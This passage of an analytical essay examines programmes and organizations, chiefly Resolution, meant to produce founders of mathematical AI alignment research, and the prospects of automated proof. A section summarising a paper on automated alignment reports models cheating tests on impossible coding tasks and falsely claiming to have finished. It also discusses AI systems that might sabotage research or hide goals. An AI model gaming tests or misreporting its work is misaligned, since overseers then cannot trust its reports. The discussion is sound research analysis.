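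None of Catalyze's eleven places went to a theory group, but this is only weak evidence against general incubators. The MATS alumni page mentions about one theory group for every five empirical ones. If each of the eleven places had independently had a one-in-six chance of going to a theory group, there would have been a 13% chance that none did. The proportion of theorists among new founders could easily be lower than one in six, since Catalyze also supports work on hardware, law and fellowships. Its result could therefore reflect who applied rather than how it chose among them.

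The groups' plans suggest why theory would fit this format badly. Catalyze Impact introduced each group to potential donors with a short account of what it would do next and how much money it needed. Lyra wanted $100,000 for six months and expected to have hundreds of AI agents working on harder problems within three months. TamperSec had already built two versions of its hardware. A new theory group would have much less to offer at that stage, unless donors already trusted its founder.

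Catalyze also offers help finding co-founders, but at least seven of the eleven groups listed only one founder. Some of these had other staff or were looking for partners, and some founders may have preferred to work alone. Pairing a mathematician with an organizer could be especially hard, because they have to agree on an agenda that the organizer may not be able to judge.

Halcyon Futures and Seldon Lab also support new AI safety organizations. It is unclear how many of those organizations do mathematical theory, so the count of zero covers only Catalyze's pilot.

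MATS opened a track for founding and field-building in autumn 2026. Fellows receive $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. The track is too new to have produced an organization. It runs alongside the MATS theory track on the same dates, which is an advantage for theory because a mathematician with a research agenda could meet a founder who needs one. They may still not work together, since each spends ten weeks on a separate project with a separate mentor. MATS could easily test whether introductions help by introducing some of them in the first week and asking later how many had formed teams.

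### The traits each programme supplies

| Programme | Mathematical depth | Alignment context | Willingness and ability to run an organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | Not required or taught | Some required, more taught | Selected for resourcefulness; offered help with grants |
| Iliad's Intensive | Required to some degree | Taught | Not taught |
| Iliad's Fellowship | Required | Developed with a mentor | Not required; offers help with proposals |
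| Catalyze Impact | Not required | Founders mostly bring their own | Required; offers co-founder matching and introductions to donors |

None of these programmes could teach someone deep mathematics from scratch in a few months. Iliad teaches a few advanced subjects but relies mostly on the years of training its participants got elsewhere. The programmes can therefore produce theory founders only by changing what trained mathematicians work on or by finding them partners.

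Iliad seems the most promising of the four for theory, because most mathematicians lack alignment context and a programme can teach much of it. But its graduates may join an existing group or continue working alone rather than found a new one. Participants in general incubators already want to found something, but few can lead mathematical research. Sending ten Iliad fellows to an incubator might produce more theory groups than expanding either programme separately, provided that some of the ten want to found a group and have research problems that need a team.

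This division into traits leaves something out, as Refine illustrates. Leake and Gietelink Oldenziel did not go through a programme that taught advanced mathematics or management, yet they helped start two of the four theory groups founded in 2023 and 2024. Selecting people who were already independent-minded may have mattered more than anything Refine taught. If so, a larger programme that taught the same lessons to more conventional people would turn a smaller share of them into founders.

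### Measuring the results after two years

Nearly all the evidence comes from the programmes themselves, and most of it describes how participants felt or what organizers hoped, which doesn't show whether participants become founders. A follow-up two years after each programme ends would fall in February 2028 for the residency, around May 2028 for the first Intensive and in December 2028 for MATS's founding track.

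An evaluator of these programmes should count groups that still operate, employ at least two researchers and have money from someone other than the programme. For each group, the evaluator should check whether the main output is mathematics and who supplied the agenda, the management and the introductions. People who joined an existing theory group and people who won grants to work alone should each have a separate column, because they add theory without adding an organization.

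The evaluator would also need to know what participants had before they arrived. A mathematician who came with an agenda, a partner and a promised grant might have founded an organization without the programme. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would partly correct for this, since the two groups should have had similar abilities and plans. Iliad rejected 24 applicants for its April course, so it has at least a small comparison group.

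A single cohort is too small to show whether the Intensive produces founders. If 2% of participants eventually started a theory organization, a cohort of 16 would have a 72% chance of producing none. For 150 participants the chance would be 5%, so the combined results of all six rounds in 2026 would be far more informative. At a 2% rate, Iliad would pay about $250,000 in allowances for each new organization, before the cost of teaching, offices and meals. That could be a good price if the organizations would not otherwise exist, but not if most of the founders had already decided to start them.

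Iliad may already have an even more useful record, because it offered to help residents and fellows submit proposals to funders. It could report how many proposed a new group, how many of those got money, and why the others were not funded. If 20 had proposed groups and funders had rejected 18, the shortage would be of money or convincing agendas. If only one had proposed a group and the rest had asked for personal grants, few mathematicians would have wanted to found anything, even with alignment context and help in applying.

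## Do a large organization and automated mathematics ease the shortage?

A mathematician who can lead research inside someone else's organization doesn't need to found one. Resolution offers theorists that option and also hopes AI systems will do much of their mathematics. If both ideas work, the field would need fewer founders to produce the same amount of theory.

### From Sequent to Resolution

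*Sequent*, by Irving, Alex HT and colleagues, announced on 10 June 2026 that seven people were starting a nonprofit of the same name, with most of its staff in Berkeley and others in London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Earlier, at OpenAI and DeepMind, he helped establish what is now the main alignment technique, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau also came from AISI, and the other four founders from Timaeus.

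Sequent planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and wanted to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. If it could show that AI systems helped it explore many lines of research at once, it would try to raise at least ten times as much, partly because heavy use of AI models is expensive. The founders had considered joining an AI company, where they would have had better access to models. They stayed independent because they wanted to be able to speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment, and because they thought safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few approaches.

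The research directors would run their own teams under Irving, and outsiders could propose new research areas. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded later that month, Irving said some areas might have only a few people.

The nonprofit changed its name from Sequent to Resolution after two weeks. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a former colleague's startup, which works on mathematical proofs that software is correct, had launched as Sequent about a month earlier. The nonprofit also opened its first hiring round.

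Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, if paid in full, would exceed the founders' original target. Resolution, which had no other funder at the start, set aside a small part of the grant for alignment research elsewhere and for shared services that it uses. Its hiring plans also grew. According to an advertisement for operations staff on Effective Altruism's job board, the organization is growing to more than 60 people in six months. Its current number of staff is unclear.

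Known recruits include a five-person agent foundations team and David Africa, formerly of AISI, whom MATS's *David Demitri Africa* lists as a research scientist. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he is joining Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni to continue the kind of research that MIRI's team did. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when agents can trust one another, and better foundations for game theory. Hänni is very likely the Kaarel whom Hobbhahn wanted to fund in 2023, when Kaarel's group, Cadenza Labs, was seeking funding.

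It is unclear whether Timaeus still operates separately. The people who led its research, management and engineering all helped found Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers joined them. The job site Simplify reproduces Resolution's recruitment text under the name Timaeus Research Inc., which may mean Resolution took over Timaeus's legal entity. But the text appears to be machine-written, and the site may have confused the two names. If Timaeus has merged into Resolution, then founding Resolution did not increase the number of theory organizations.

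### How many research directions can one management team carry?

Suppose that running any organization takes 40 hours a week for fundraising, accounts, legal duties and meetings with the board. Each research direction adds 10 hours. If several directions share an organization, each pair of them adds another hour, because someone has to settle how they divide money, space and computing. These figures are invented. For n directions, separate organizations need 50n hours a week in total, while a single organization needs

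40 + 10n + n(n − 1)/2.

| Research directions | Hours a week in separate organizations | Hours a week in one organization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 61 |
| 4 | 200 | 86 |
| 6 | 300 | 115 |
| 8 | 400 | 148 |

Three full-time managers could run either two organizations with one research direction each or one organization with six. If managers were the scarce input, sharing them in one organization would triple the number of directions. Counting organizations would miss this increase, because all six directions would count as one organization.

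The advantage depends on how much the directions interfere with one another. If each pair took five hours to manage instead of one, the three managers could handle only four directions. Resolution's directors have a lot of autonomy, which should keep this time low. But its founders also want ideas to pass between areas, and joint projects would give the managers more to settle.

Research directors would still have to manage people, since they hire and lead their own teams. Holness-Tofts suggests in *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, MATS's description of his mentoring for the fellowship, that a fellow could write a management playbook for researchers who are new to leading teams. The main work directors would avoid is running the institution. This would help someone like Murfet, who in 2023 was used to supervising students but wanted advice on building a scientific institution. It would be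 less help to a mathematician who wants to work alone.

Pooling also makes several directions depend on the same organization. If six separate organizations each had an independent 20% chance of failing, all six would fail about once in 16,000 cases. If one organization with the same 20% chance of failing carried all six directions, all six would end in one case out of five. An average of 4.8 directions would survive either way, but if the field needs at least one to succeed, there is reason to prefer separate organizations. Resolution's reliance on a single funder makes this a practical concern.

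### Where the research leaders come from

Sharing managers increases the amount of theory only if there are people who would lead research if someone else ran the organization. If Resolution hired six directors who would not otherwise have led a research programme, the field would gain six programmes. It would gain only two if four of the directors left groups that then closed.

All seven founders already worked on alignment, so the launch mostly moved people between organizations. AISI lost its chief scientist and the person who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project. AISI now thinks a similar funding programme is unlikely in 2026, though it may have other reasons. Irving says he moved back to the United States for family reasons. Resolution may still make these people more productive by giving them colleagues and computing power.

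The agent foundations team is better evidence that a large organization can help. Five theorists could start work together without first finding a board, a fundraiser and someone to handle payroll. It is unclear whether they would have formed a team without Resolution, or what research they gave up to join.

Resolution offers much higher pay than theory groups used to. Its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a September 2026 advertisement, lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. Researchers who can complete a well-defined project would typically earn $236,000 or $346,000, and someone who can lead a broader area would probably earn $451,000. ARC's *Researcher (expression of interest)* lists $150,000 to $400,000 for most people. Timaeus once advertised posts at $70,000 to $140,000.

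These salaries could attract mathematicians who would not leave a university or an AI company for a small nonprofit. They also make it harder for a new group to recruit. Hobbhahn's starter package allowed at most $300,000 per person for a year, which would not cover a $346,000 salary. A founder with that budget would have to find people willing to earn less than Resolution might pay them, or persuade funders to give more.

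Sequent's founders warned that their recruiting might worsen the shortage of people for founding teams. They planned to hire experienced researchers but did not "currently plan to recruit or develop" people who still needed substantial mentorship. They acknowledged this could reduce opportunities for newcomers and asked for ideas, such as positions like postdoctoral fellowships for young researchers with their own agendas. They also promised to encourage funders to support smaller groups.

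Resolution has since moved a little towards training. Gillen's team plans to hire interns and junior researchers after it recruits more experienced ones, and Demski is running a stream in the MATS theory track. Holness-Tofts has offered MATS fellows who want to start AI safety research organizations help with strategy, hiring and finding co-founders, though he says they would need a separate mentor for their research direction.

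His requirements favour organizers. Applicants need either an impressive record outside AI safety, such as helping a startup grow as an early employee, or experience running something like a research fellowship. A mathematician with an agenda but no such record would probably do better to join one of these fellows who is looking for a co-founder.

Even a well-funded employer may struggle to find senior people. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI had found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. Resolution pays more than a government can, so its next few senior appointments will help show whether a better-paying employer can find new leaders. It will have done so if most of its directors come from universities and had never led alignment research. If most come from ARC, Simplex and similar groups, it will mainly have gathered existing leaders in one place.

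### What AI systems proved in 2026

At AISI, Irving's team had tried to bring more researchers into alignment. He describes Resolution as a shift towards relying on machines, although it will still employ many people. Sequent thought the time was right because AI systems that write code had improved quickly since late 2025 and could now run experiments. It also cited AI systems' recent disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

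On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Outside mathematicians have had almost no time to examine the manuscripts.

If a specialist needs 20 hours to check one manuscript, checking all 722 would take 14,440 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. If every proof were in Lean, the specialist would only have to confirm that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, which would take 18 weeks at an hour each. Someone who understands alignment would need additional time to work out which results could make an AI system safer.

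Because a computer can check a proof, developers can train AI systems to find proofs without a person judging each attempt. Irving therefore thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments. His co-founders agree that theory helps separate good ideas from bad ones, writing that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They add that their proofs will be about simplified models, so even a correct proof will leave doubts that experiments could reduce.

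### Choosing what to prove

The same founders wrote that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". Suppose a theorist defines an honest AI system as one that never asserts anything it considers false. An AI system might then prove that a certain training method always produces honest models, and Lean could confirm every step. A model trained this way could still deceive people by telling them only the truths that support a false conclusion, because the definition leaves out part of what people mean by honesty.

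Irving hopes that researchers will spend more of their time on such choices while AI systems suggest and prove conjectures, look for counterexamples and run numerical experiments. He gives the example of a company that trains a model, asks it to generate data, trains it on that data and repeats. Real training uses perhaps thousands of ways of asking for data, but a theorist might reduce the process to a few equations.

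A good simplification would reproduce some puzzling behaviour of real models. For example, a model that researchers trained to write insecure code began to praise dictators. In another case, a model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Someone has to decide what to keep in the equations to explain both results. AI systems could then explore what the equations imply for different training methods.

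Irving thinks the necessary definitions may be fairly simple, since few first-rate theorists have looked for them. He considers creativity with definitions a mark of the best theorists and hopes it will carry over to alignment. If he is right, a strong mathematician or physicist could become useful before spending years learning about alignment. The plan to have newcomers work alongside people who already know the problem would also help.

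Gillen is less optimistic about automation in agent foundations. He joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up the work, but isn't sure how much it will help. He also thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. His team is trying to invent new theory for understanding minds, so it may spend less time than other teams on problems that are ready for an AI system to solve.

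If AI makes proofs ten times faster, a theorist who spends half their time on proofs would work about 1.8 times as fast overall, while one who spends a fifth of their time on them would work only about 1.2 times as fast.

### Errors that are hard to notice

Irving and Pfau had already co-written a detailed criticism of plans to automate alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if the AI systems doing the research are not secretly trying to sabotage it, the research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

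Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear standards of success, while others, such as judging what an experiment implies about a future model, do not. Alignment requires many judgements without clear standards, because nobody can safely test a superintelligent system by releasing it and seeing whether it causes a disaster. Researchers have to test weaker systems or simplified settings and then decide how relevant the results are. If people make consistent mistakes in these judgements, AI systems trained to win their approval will learn the same mistakes.

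Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to find than errors in human research. Training AI systems to win reviewers' approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. The systems may make mistakes that no person would make, or use arguments that nobody can follow. They produce so much work that reviewers may rush. Copies of the same model are likely to share the same blind spots.

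Shared errors can undermine a whole body of research. Suppose ten papers each test whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each test would miss such a model 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten tests would miss it about six times in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, and every test fails if it is. The chance that all ten miss the model is then about 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Checking the mathematics in each paper would not reveal that the theory is wrong.

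Other sciences often recover from such mistakes. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get a chance to correct a mistaken safety assessment if it leads someone to deploy a dangerous system.

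Bowkis and colleagues rely mostly on argument, supported by examples from existing models. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures were fairly easy to catch, so they don't show how often AI systems would make undetectable errors in alignment research. The researchers propose a more direct test, in which one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of papers and another uses AI to look for them.

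Resolution plans to guard against errors by testing theoretical predictions in experiments and having models from different developers check each other's work. These checks should catch mistakes peculiar to one model. They would help less if all the models had learned the same mistaken idea from similar data, or if the theory and the experiment relied on the same poor definition. Resolution's philosophy team plans to study whether people should delegate any conceptual work to AI systems, and which work they can delegate safely.

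### How cheap proofs change what a founder needs

If AI systems can prove most well-stated theorems, a founder may need less skill at finding proofs. In the invented population of 20,000, 5% could lead a theory programme and 10% had alignment context, so 100 people had both. If AI help doubled the share who could lead to 10%, there would be 200 possible research leads. But a leader would also have to choose among many more results, which might require a better understanding of alignment. If only 5% met that higher standard, there would again be 100.

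Technical depth would still be useful. A person may learn to recognize a promising definition by proving theorems about many bad ones. A founder who has never done this could struggle to see why an AI system's result is trivial, or why a small change in an assumption would make it false. The ability to produce proofs would become less scarce sooner than the ability to understand them.

Alignment context and judgement would become more valuable. Bowkis and colleagues count deciding how to divide effort among research directions as a hard-to-supervise task, and it is a large part of a research founder's job. If a proof takes one person six months, a poorly chosen question wastes those six months. With AI help, the same question could produce dozens of correct but unhelpful papers that a whole team then builds on.

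The effect on management is less clear. A researcher whose AI tools do the work of several assistants has fewer people to hire and supervise, and might do without an organization. But that researcher would need money for computing, and perhaps for the security needed to use the most capable models. Someone would have to raise the money and negotiate with AI companies, so people who can run an institution could remain scarce even if teams became smaller.

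Automation could also reduce the supply of future founders. Sequent's founders wrote that people develop research judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship. Newcomers often begin with the small, well-defined problems that AI systems can most easily take over. If organizations stop hiring people to work on these problems, fewer newcomers will get the practice they need to lead research later.

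Irving expects AI systems to acquire judgement too, less than a few years after they become skilled at checkable tasks. If he is right, the shortage of people with good judgement could matter much less before a programme started today could train many new research leaders. If the lag is longer, the field could have plenty of proofs but too few people able to decide which ones it needs.
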